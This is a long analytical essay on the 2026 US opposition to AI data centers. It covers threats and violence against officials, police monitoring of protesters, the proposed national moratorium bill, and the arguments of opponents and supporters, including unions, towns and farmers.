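There seems to be no systematic national count of violence and threats over data centers. Heatmap called the Indianapolis shooting the third incident of 2026 but did not explain how it had searched for others. The first was in February, when police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to shoot a developer's employees. The second was in March, when a California company sued activists, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved in its project. Only the shooting was an act of violence, and the California case rests on the claims of a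 company whose project the activists were trying to stop.

In May, Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned over death threats connected with a 1.4 GW project for OpenAI and Oracle. "I can't take it anymore," she told a board meeting. The sender of one message hoped that board members would die of Lyme disease. The board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but a dispute over that decision ended in a settlement and construction went ahead. This account comes from *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek story reprinted by the Miami Herald.

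Officials don't always reveal what the threats were, and when they don't, outsiders can't tell whether someone planned violence or posted an angry insult. In Imperial County, California, the county's statement about the 22-year-old arrested over Facebook posts didn't include the words he had allegedly used or the developer's name, MCAC reported. Emporia's city manager called the threats there credible, and a columnist for News From The States filed a public records request to find out more about them.

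A Memphis city council meeting about data centers in early October led to protests, calls to police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026). The council was due to vote two weeks later on pausing new data centers for up to a year.

Two more serious cases often appear on lists of data center violence, but both need qualification. In one, prosecutors say, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 10 and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Investigators found writings that warned of "our impending extinction." His motive was apparently fear of AI itself rather than a zoning dispute.

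In June, federal authorities charged five people with conspiring to murder spectators at the president's mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn. Prosecutors say the suspects planned to explode drones over the crowd and shoot people as they fled. One suspect had joined an online group that was angry about corrupt officials, the Epstein files and the amount of local water that data centers use.

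The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies terrorism, has tried to measure threats online. It first warned, in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), of a rise in threats to sabotage data centers. For *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), its researchers used automated searches and manual reading to collect posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026, mostly on X and Reddit.

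Hundreds of posts contained threatening language, ranging from harassment to threats of direct violence, but they were a small fraction of all the posts against data centers. Most of the direct threats targeted buildings and equipment, while a small minority targeted council members, planning commissioners or companies. Many people used words like "fire" or "kill" about data centers without naming a specific one.

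The center did not publish the total number of posts, so readers cannot calculate what fraction were threats. Its searches may also have missed many threats, because some users misspell words such as "arson" or use emojis to avoid moderators, and much of the local organizing happens on Facebook, where deputies found the alleged threats in Imperial County. The finding that threats are rare is probably still right, because only a very large undercount would reverse it.

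Online threats did not reliably predict what people then did. Sabotage was the most common threat, but the clearest act of violence was against a councilor. None of the American incidents that the center listed in July was an attack on a data center. Its only example of such an attack was in the Netherlands, where Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft site.

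### The Philadelphia bulletin and other police files

Fusion centers are offices where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. States and cities set them up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One of them, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, operates inside the Philadelphia Police Department. In December 2025 it sent other police agencies a confidential bulletin about data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in The Intercept, in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

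Analysts at the center wrote that "domestic violent extremists," a term covering everyone from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. They warned of physical attacks and cyberattacks around Philadelphia and said three planned data centers in the region could become targets of future protests. They acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target AI data centers" in the area.

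Their evidence came from news reports and social media. One unnamed user had said they wanted to "burn down" data centers. Other examples included a Facebook meme and references to a movement against robots in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

A court would probably not treat most of this as a threat. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called the remark political hyperbole. A wish to burn down data centers, with no particular one in mind, is even less specific.

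Police can generally read public posts without a warrant, whether or not the posts are criminal. The more serious problem is that the bulletin lists "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. An officer could apply that phrase to a sit-in, a noisy rally or Claridge's clapping in Emporia, none of which suggests that anyone is planning violence. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that he was troubled to see police associate AI skeptics with terrorists.

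In 2010 Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologized because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking. Karen Feridun, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, said police had spied on her campaign against fracking. She said activists saw the new monitoring of data center opponents as an attempt to intimidate them.

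Analysts outside Philadelphia were also tracking opposition to AI. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. WIRED linked this monitoring to President Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism. A counterterrorism office warned in one of the reports that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers. Tom's Hardware criticized that report for grouping different ideologies, ordinary worries and even online trolling together.

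### Whether the risk justifies the monitoring

There is a plausible reason to expect more attacks on people like Gibson. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argued that violence moves toward easier targets as executives hire guards and companies secure their campuses. A council member who approves a rezoning usually has no guards and a public home address. People who blame AI for losing a job may also find it easier to identify who voted for the local data center than who is responsible for their job loss.

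This theory is about who might become a target and doesn't predict how often attacks will happen. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, told Heatmap in April that she did not expect "a huge uptick in violence against people," though she was worried about more sabotage. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), published a month later, reported that some of the most threatening language appeared during local decisions about construction.

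After the Indianapolis shooting, the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that supports data centers, blamed opponents' "heated and false language" and said it had consequences. They had no evidence that any particular campaign had influenced the shooter, and police had not identified a suspect.

Commentators on both the left and the right have criticized the monitoring. Will Bunch, a left-wing columnist, called the movement "remarkably nonviolent" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist*. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative, accused police of silencing Americans on behalf of technology companies in The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026). Horowitz also dismissed the evidence of danger as largely "a handful of unverified threats against politicians." That understates the evidence, since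 police found bullet holes in Gibson's door.

Bunch's description fits the numbers better. There was one shooting, compared with 142 rallies on July 18 alone, hundreds of local opposition groups, and many crowded council meetings. Even if the White House plot counts as data center violence, violent incidents are a tiny share of the total. Threats are more common than violence and also do harm. Because of them, Saline Township lost its treasurer and Emporia residents could not speak at two meetings.

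Even if few opponents are violent, a single attacker can kill someone. But opposition to data centers is too common to help police much in identifying attackers. If 71% of American adults oppose a local data center, that is roughly 190 million people. If one in a million of them were planning violence, police would be looking for about 190 people among those 190 million.

The known cases also suggest that tips and reports of specific threats are more useful to police than monitoring opponents. The investigation of the White House plot began when a suspect's mother called police to say that her son had been stockpiling weapons. In Troy and Imperial County, police acted on alleged threats against particular people. The Philadelphia analysts warned of violence four months before the Indianapolis shooting, but they expected extremists to attack data centers near Philadelphia, so their warning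 would not have helped protect a councilor's home in Indiana.

Many extremism researchers share some of the critics' concerns. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to carry out an attack and steps toward one. It warns that treating opponents in general as extremists would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make the few dangerous people harder to find. Doing so could also persuade some people that peaceful protest is useless. Abrams, who thinks violence against technology is accelerating, also wants police to focus on signs of violent intent.

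A resident of Dixon, Illinois, used Facebook to organize a protest outside the home of Tom Demmer, a former state representative who was promoting a 387-acre data center site. Police arrested the organizer 12 hours later on felony charges of intimidation and stalking, saying his messages had made Demmer fear for his family's safety. According to Horowitz, police produced no credible evidence that anyone planned violence.

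Demmer's fear is easy to understand after what happened to Gibson, and a protest at someone's home has a specific target. Local governments can restrict such protests. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing aimed at a particular house. But organizing a picket is very different from threatening to hurt someone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show at least that the person consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. If the messages in Dixon only invited people to protest, Demmer's fear would not be enough to make them threats.

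## The case for stopping new data centers

People who want to stop new data centers include Trump voters, democratic socialists, farmers and civil rights lawyers. Some object only to the chosen site, while others oppose AI data centers anywhere. Most of them agree that local people pay for buildings that enrich companies elsewhere, that officials make the decisions in secret, and that waiting a year or two does little harm compared with a mistake that lasts for decades. The complaint about secrecy is the best documented. The argument for waiting is strong for a single town but much weaker for the whole country.

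### Farmers, neighbors and environmental groups

In the summer of 2026, conservative farmers and members of the Nebraska Sierra Club filled the firehouse in Murdock, a village of about 275 people, to complain that data center development was moving too quickly. Labor leaders disagreed. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer, said that with so much ground disappearing every year, "our food source is in trouble" (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026, *Polarized America united around one issue*).

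Data centers seem unlikely to threaten the national food supply. The United States has roughly 880 million acres of farmland, and a thousand campuses of 1,000 acres each would take about 0.1% of it. The local worry makes more sense. Activists near Murdock feared that one energy company's plans for more than 1,300 acres would bring both a data center and its own gas power plant, and that farmers who didn't sell would have to live beside them.

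The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape* quotes Brian Ingram, a Trump voter who lives near the site of a proposed data center in Sand Springs, Oklahoma. Ingram said the president and the state's governor both want data centers, but "these things don't affect these people." The sign on his lawn read "Jesus Was Born on Ag Land." In the same article, one of his neighbors, a man who raises roping horses, compared the developer's promises to chocolate icing on a dog turd.

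In southern New Mexico, opponents worry about water. Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex, in a county where farmers already have to cut back on water. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family who ran for the county commission as a Republican, expected that "those big companies are going to win" if farmers had to compete for the remaining supply. Oracle says its cooling system will use little water.

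Environmental groups brought a national argument about fossil fuels to the dispute, and some of their organizers needed a new cause. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on December 31, 2025, and its campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to fighting data centers, as Yoder reported. Earlier in December, the advocacy group Food & Water Watch had sent Congress a letter in which more than 250 organizations called the construction boom "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation" and asked for a national moratorium. The letter had more than 520 signers by June 2026, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

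The NAACP, a civil rights organization, focuses on who will live with the pollution from data centers. *How the NAACP Is Stopping Dirty Data*, an essay in Nonprofit Quarterly by a member of its environmental staff, compared data centers to fracking and other industries that took wealth out of Black communities and left pollution behind. One of the NAACP's nine principles on data centers is "Jobs cannot justify harm." With two environmental law groups, the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its operations in South Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP says xAI then added pollution controls to some of its gas turbines and removed others.

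The NAACP's position is narrower than Food & Water Watch's. In the playbook it released in January, it aims to have data centers "developed responsibly, equitably" (NAACP, 2026). Its *Frontline Framework Community Guiding Principles* are for people who want to stop harmful data centers, build cleaner ones, or both. It recommends local moratoriums where residents can't get information or a clear chance to take part.

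### Populists on the right and the left

Amy Kremer of HumansFirst compares opposition to data centers with the Tea Party. She argues that in both cases conservative voters found that their own party's leaders had stopped listening. She told Axios that Washington politicians are "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires." Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes her on the technology executives who have allied themselves with Trump: "All they care about is power and control and money."

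Others on the right present the issue as one of freedom and home. In *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer*, DeWeese and Meder attributed the opposition to residents who see the culture of their communities changing and their property losing value, and rejected the charge that radical leftists and China were behind it. By September, a sitting member of the Republican National Committee had broken with Trump over data centers (Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

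Opposing data centers on grounds of liberty is awkward, because liberty also includes a farmer's right to sell land. Land near Murdock usually sells for about $10,000 an acre, and developers sometimes offer four times that. Stroy herself conceded that such an offer "would be hard to turn down." A conservative who wants the county to forbid the sale has to argue that the harm to the neighbors outweighs the owner's right to sell. That argument has always been the basis for zoning, but the Tea Party did not usually make it.

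On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders objects to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of the economy and democracy. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York blames AI companies for helping immigration agents surveil people, for sexual deepfakes and for higher electric bills, and says Congress should "choose humanity over profit." Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

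Kremer and Sanders blame much the same people and support some similar policies. Kremer organized a letter from conservative leaders calling for strict vetting of AI, and Sanders wants the government to approve AI products before release. But Sanders also wants AI companies to share their wealth with the public, which many people at a HumansFirst rally would probably oppose.

### Opposition to AI itself

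Some opponents object to data centers mainly because of the AI that runs inside them. They have no say in what OpenAI trains next, but they can speak at a rezoning hearing.

Opponents' reasons vary widely. Some fear losing their jobs, and others fear human extinction. *We the People*, an Action Network call for a protest in Washington, warned of a "techno-state" that would use AI for surveillance, deportation and killing by drone. A Spitfire News writer who largely opposes generative AI in its current form objected first to its use to create sexual images of people without their consent, and then to noise and air pollution.

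Opponents who fear AI need much bigger victories than neighbors do. If a developer leaves Sand Springs for another town, Ingram has won completely, but these opponents have gained a few months at most, because the same chips will run somewhere else. Better cooling or fairer power prices wouldn't satisfy them either, so they tend to favor national or international limits, even when they attend local council meetings.

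### Who pays and who gains

Project Jupiter shows why residents think the gains go elsewhere. Oracle expects its $165 billion complex to create 1,500 long-term jobs, or one for every $110 million invested. Mike Gage, who heads Nebraska's labor federation, defended data centers by pointing to a decades-old one in Council Bluffs, Iowa, that still employs about 60 people. Opponents could use the same figure to argue that data centers create few jobs.

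Data centers also bring towns tax revenue. Sand Springs' city manager, Mike Carter, said a data center would almost certainly become "the dominant part of our tax base," overtaking Walmart. Oracle predicts $4.7 billion in taxes from Project Jupiter. The opponents' claim is therefore stronger where officials have waived most of the tax, as Abilene did with its 85% abatement, than where the town keeps the money and spends it on schools.

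A data center may also harm people outside the town that collects its taxes. Utilities spread costs among their customers, and rivers and air cross city limits. Someone ten miles away can face a higher bill or a lower water level in their well without receiving any of the tax revenue or being able to vote for the town council. How often data centers raise bills or damage water supplies is a separate question, but if they do, letting the host town decide alone will not protect everyone affected.

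### Secret buyers

Local officials in Tucson, Arizona, signed a five-year nondisclosure agreement with Amazon that the public did not learn about for two years. The proposed data center would have required the city to annex land in the Sonoran Desert that was zoned "rural homestead" until June 2025. The city council unanimously rejected the project.

Sand Springs annexed 827 acres of farmland miles outside town and began secret talks with a large technology company. Hundreds of people came to meetings about the project, but in January 2026, the month of the rezoning hearing, they still did not know the company's name. Carter promised to reveal it before the hearing. In Coweta, on the other side of Tulsa, opponents put up a sign reading "NDAs BETRAY" and petitioned the city to fire an official who had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

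Carter defended such agreements as ordinary, saying Sand Springs had signed them with other large corporations, including Olive Garden. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn where a developer plans to expand, and landowners would raise their prices if they knew that one of the world's richest companies was buying.

The concern about land prices is valid, but the added cost is small. At the prices near Murdock, paying four times the usual rate for 1,300 acres would cost an extra $39 million, about a quarter of one percent of the $15 billion that Vantage planned to spend in Port Washington. Any saving from secrecy also comes at the expense of local landowners, who sell for less because they don't know who is buying.

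Developers can reasonably ask for confidentiality while they negotiate for land. But once a developer holds an option, the price is fixed, and a rezoning hearing normally comes after that. By then, developers have a much weaker case for hiding the company's name, or the project's power and water needs, from residents who are about to testify on it. The comparison with Olive Garden doesn't help much either, because a restaurant chain's new locations don't put a comparable load on a region's power grid.

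Opponents in New Mexico complain of a different kind of secrecy. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public when it approved a well permit for Project Jupiter (Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In August the state's Supreme Court halted the $165 billion project's use of water from a new well until it could settle the dispute.

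Residents who discover one hidden agreement also have reason to doubt what officials tell them next, including true statements about taxes or water. A developer may save some money on land through secrecy and then lose the vote because of it.

### The argument for waiting

Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch argued that construction had spread so fast that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button" (Engelfried, 2026, *The data center backlash that's uniting America*). Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 campaign, warned in June that building now could "lock us into decades of higher costs and greater climate risks."

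Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision "option value". It is high when delay does little harm and people will learn something useful in the meantime. Opponents are right that data centers are hard to undo. A 1,000-acre campus is unlikely to become cropland again, and a gas plant can run for 30 years or more.

A year also gives a town time to write zoning rules, pay for a water study, and talk to people who live beside an existing campus. The town may lose the project if the developer chooses to build elsewhere, which should worry a council that already knows it wants the taxes. But if the council doesn't know what it would be approving, it risks less by waiting than by deciding without that information.

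The same reasoning is harder to apply to the whole country. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026. The companies could put some of that money to other uses during a pause, but a sudden halt would leave buildings half-finished and put many construction workers out of a job. Someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe can reasonably accept those losses. Worries about noise or farmland could justify refusing particular sites, but not stopping every project at once.

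### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders introduced a Senate bill for a national moratorium on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has no end date, although their offices describe the moratorium as temporary. The moratorium would remain in force until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it.

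Under those conditions, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Any data center built afterward could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject it.

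The bill covers more than very large campuses. It applies to any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or equipment that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. New York's order starts at 50 megawatts.

The bill would bar new construction and require developers to stop work on unfinished buildings. It would also halt "upgrading" at existing AI data centers. It does not define that word either, but its definition of a data center includes the equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count. If so, the bill would restrain AI companies much more than a ban on new buildings alone would.

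The bill's findings suggest that this is deliberate. Nearly all of their 16 warnings and appeals are about AI, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the technology has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Only one, about a Meta campus in Louisiana, concerns the size or power use of a data center.

One objection is that companies would build abroad instead. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify for exports at first. The ban could keep American chips out of a new data center campus in Saudi Arabia, but it could not stop China from building with its own chips.

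The bill is also in tension with the principle that communities should decide. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, objected to Sanders's original call for a moratorium, saying "He would block new data centers even if states want them." He was right about that. Harwood, North Dakota, sided with data centers in November, but under this bill its residents would still have to wait for Congress. Supporters can answer that the effects of AI reach beyond Harwood, but that reply relies on the argument about AI rather than on local consent.

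At the end of August, both versions of the moratorium bill were still in committee, and the House version had 15 sponsors, all Democrats (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). On September 16, the House passed a milder bipartisan bill meant to make data centers cover their energy costs (Merino, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*, 2026).

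Supporters tried again after the midterms. On November 17 several House Democrats called for the moratorium outside the Capitol (Times Republican (2026), *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). They included William Lawrence, the Michigan climate organizer, by then a representative-elect. The next day Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*).

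The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again. The new committee should be friendlier to it. Its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, endorsed a national pause in June. But a month later he said he would try to pass "federal guardrails" first and keep a moratorium as a threat (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said in July that his caucus had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Even if Democratic leaders changed their minds, Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

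### Where the opponents disagree

*The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026) reports that Hernando County, Florida, approved a one-year moratorium on data center applications, while the group No Data Centers Hernando County wants a permanent ban. Both measures block data centers at first, but officials who want a pause should use the year to write rules. Residents who want a ban have little interest in rules that would eventually let a data center in.

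Food & Water Watch has moved between these positions, or at least changed how it describes its own. Its December 2025 letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *250 Environmental Orgs Ask Congress for Moratorium on New Data Centers*, asked for a moratorium until adequate regulations were in place. By June its organizing director, Emily Wurth, wanted the public to consider "not how, but if" the industry could operate responsibly. A local official negotiating with such a group would want to know which it meant, since no conditions would satisfy a group that had already decided to oppose data centers outright.

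Ken Winston, a lawyer for the Nebraska Sierra Club, accepts that data centers are "going to happen somewhere" but thinks a community should be able to refuse one. Three Indigenous groups have asked for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands only (AI Now Institute). Kremer does not support even a temporary halt like New York's.

Democrats with presidential ambitions are also split. Ocasio-Cortez wants to halt construction, while Representative Ro Khanna of California has offered a resolution for a data center bill of rights. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presented this as a choice between competing visions.

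The coalition can survive these differences while the only decision is whether to approve a particular project, because everyone in it opposes approval. It will have more trouble when a developer offers clean power, public documents and a large payment to the town. The NAACP and some farmers might negotiate, but people who fear AI would have no reason to.

### Whether this is only "not in my backyard"

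Some opponents object to having a data center in their area, not to data centers in general. Allen Prather, who led the petition drive against the data center in Coweta, wanted it to "go away and go someplace else." Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, told Silicon Valley in a campaign ad to build its "liberal empire" somewhere else.

The opposition in Seattle is harder to explain as people objecting only to data centers near their own homes. The climate group 350 Seattle and other activists held public discussions about data centers in the autumn of 2025, before anyone had announced a large one in the city. They were thinking of helping towns in central Washington that already faced proposals. News broke in April 2026 that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centers in Seattle itself, and the city then adopted a moratorium. A national moratorium, which 520 organizations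 have requested, also would not shift data centers from one community to another.

"Not in my backyard" is a serious criticism when people block something they need, such as housing or a hospital, and expect others to make room for it. The criticism is weaker when neighbors doubt that they need a data center, or expect most of the benefit to go to shareholders in another state. Trump said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist data centers. When asked about this, Ocasio-Cortez replied, "How about we put one in Mar-a-Lago?" She was joking, but she had a fair point about who can turn down a data center without being called selfish.

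Prather's position still has a problem that hers does not. If every town sends its data center to the next one, none get built, including those that most people would have accepted in a suitable place. Opponents who want that result can say so, but those who only want a better site need some idea of where it would be and what its residents should get in return.

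## The case for building data centers

President Trump's reply to people like Prather, who want data centers built somewhere else, is that the other town will get rich. There are "plenty of other places that want them," he wrote on August 31, 2026, in the same post in which he predicted a "backwards and poor" future for communities that refuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026).

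Technology companies, construction unions, some local officials and some farmers agree with Trump, though for different reasons. His argument depends on a race with China, while a farmer who wants to sell a field only has to show that the neighbors have no right to stop the sale. The supporters have a good case against a national moratorium and a reasonable one for building in many towns, but their explanation of why so many people disagree with them is much less convincing.

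### The race with China

Companies need data centers to train better AI models and to run those models for more people. The national argument for building data centers is that better AI makes a country richer and its military stronger, and that China, which wants the same advantage, will catch up if Americans stop building.

In September, Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican running for governor, argued for building data centers. Citing his security clearance, he said Americans were "in a race of computing power with the Chinese." He said the computers would also help design medicines, housing and water systems. He compared data centers to nuclear reactors, which Americans developed and then, he said, stopped building out of fear. Trump's shorter version of the argument was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Johnson (2026) collected both men's remarks in *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data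 Centers*, a critical post on a climate blog.

A town can accept all of this and still doubt that its own vote matters. If a developer moves a campus to the next county, the country still gets the same computing power. Trump's claim that plenty of places want data centers strengthens this objection. In an August interview reported in Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026), he also said the United States was leading China "by a lot." If both claims are true, a single refusal does the country very little harm.

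Supporters reply that if enough towns refuse data centers, companies can build them abroad. In September Trump complained that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Chris Backemeyer, a Democratic congressional candidate in Nebraska and a former State Department employee, had heard that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were offering to host data centers for the United States. "That scares the bejesus out of me," he said, according to Weissert and Montoya Bryan. The risk of losing data centers to other countries is a serious objection to halting construction everywhere, as Sanders proposes, but it gives Murdock little reason to accept a campus that another American town would take.

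People who fear AI itself don't think a country wins anything by being the first to build a system it can't control. Trump answers that China won't slow down, and he wrote in September that President Xi Jinping had just announced as much. But if the United States is far ahead, an American pause would delay the most advanced systems even if China kept going.

### Economic growth

After Governor Abbott called for a pause in Texas, Trump said that refusing data centers would be a mistake because the industry "could be bigger than oil" (Goldenstein, 2026). Construction provides work for builders and suppliers now, and supporters expect AI to make the rest of the economy more productive later. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* warned that stopping construction would end the AI boom and cost hundreds of thousands of jobs. *Trump calls data center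 opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026) also described the industry as propping up the economy.

The spending on data centers is a cost, and whether it makes Americans better off depends on how useful AI turns out to be and who receives the profits. Opponents mostly focus on who benefits, since a stronger national economy doesn't necessarily help the people who live beside a data center.

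The investor Gavin Baker answered with the example of Quincy, Washington, where data centers account for more than half of the local property-tax base. The example was part of a six-part case that Baker posted online and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Baker conceded more than Trump does, arguing that the government should require new data centers to use water-saving cooling systems and pointing to special power contracts as a way to protect other customers.

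The consumer group Public Citizen called Trump's position "a big grift" in *Data Centers: Trump’s Latest Personal Grift*, because his family has invested in data centers. Baker and Huang also stand to gain from construction, which is a good reason to check their figures but doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Construction unions

Building trades unions have the most immediate interest in construction. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) estimates in *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of what a typical data center costs to build. Union officials quoted in Levy's *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026) estimate that data centers provide at least 40 percent of the work hours of building trades members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those at the IBEW's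 local in the Washington, D.C., area.

The demand for electricity creates work too. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania went four years without recruiting an apprentice while power plants in the area shut down. By May it was putting together a class of more than 200 apprentices.

Critics object that construction jobs end when the building is finished. Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, replied that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs." The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council adds in its *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) that construction lasts four to six years on average and that owners then refit the buildings every several years. This is a good answer in Columbus, where an electrician can go from one data center to the next without moving, but in a rural county with a single campus, most of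 the crew will eventually leave.

The unions also have to explain why they are helping companies whose products may replace other workers. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters' union, said that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built." He may be right about any one project, but unions can't easily claim that their position makes no difference when they have so much influence over legislation. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reported that union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026. In Colorado, Democrats shelved a bill that unions opposed even after its sponsor had added tax breaks to win them over.

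Don Slaiman, an official of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers in the Washington area, wrote in August that if unions "reflexively say no," the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. A labor coalition in Colorado similarly warned that strict rules would push construction into Wyoming, where data centers might burn fossil fuels. Both arguments apply to a ban in one state but not to a national ban, which would leave no other state to move to.

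Some union members have reservations. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine locals that build data centers. An electrician on an Amazon site described 58-hour weeks in crowded conditions, and an apprentice in Columbus said there were almost no experienced workers to train her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers don't want members criticizing the projects in public. Nine locals are not a representative sample, but the apprentice's complaint matters because unions present training as one of the main benefits. Leaders of unions outside construction, including those of nurses and flight attendants, want limits on data centers, mostly because they expect employers to use AI against their members.

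### Towns that need revenue and farmers who want to sell

Data centers appeal to towns with shrinking economies because they pay taxes without sending children to school or using many other public services. The Cleveland council argues that towns can therefore gain revenue without spending much more, and warns that places that refuse data centers will "forfeit revenue, jobs, and influence" but still depend on those built elsewhere. Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations in Lincoln, Nebraska, hopes that data centers will slow the loss of skilled young people from the state.

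The weak point in the tax argument is its assumption that the town will collect the tax. Abilene, for example, waived most of it. Supporters can reply that even a small share of a very large tax bill may be more than a city like Sand Springs could get from anything else available to it.

Supporters of data centers include aging farmers who want to sell their land, according to Tavernise's *Opposition to Data Centers*. Farming in eastern Nebraska has become more expensive as diesel prices have risen, and China has bought fewer American soybeans since Trump imposed tariffs. CyrusOne, a data center company, controls nearly 400 acres near Plattsmouth. That much land would usually sell for about $4 million, but it would sell for $16 million at the prices developers sometimes offer.

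A moratorium could cost the owner of such a farm $12 million. One family would bear that loss, while its neighbors would keep their view of its fields and be spared any harm from a data center. Few campaigns against data centers have offered to compensate landowners for the loss. Cass County, which includes both towns, has approved a 12-month moratorium, so its landowners may have to wait.

### How supporters explain the opposition

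Many supporters think opponents have been misled. Brian O. Walsh, who runs the AI Infrastructure Coalition, said communities were missing out on jobs and security because of opposition "fueled by misinformation," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Cleveland council describes "a politicized misinformation campaign led by special interest groups." After Representative Pallone endorsed a national pause, the plumbers and pipefitters union (UA) urged members in July to "fight back against misinformation," according to its *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026).

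Opponents commonly complain about power bills, water, noise and secrecy, and prominent supporters of data centers accept some of these complaints. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told gas executives that people in rural areas with data centers were already angry "because their electricity prices have risen a lot." Abbott said developers had earned "the backlash they deserve" by failing to work with state and local officials. Some opponents also have unlikely fears, such as the people Tavernise met in Michigan who worried that data centers would affect fertility.

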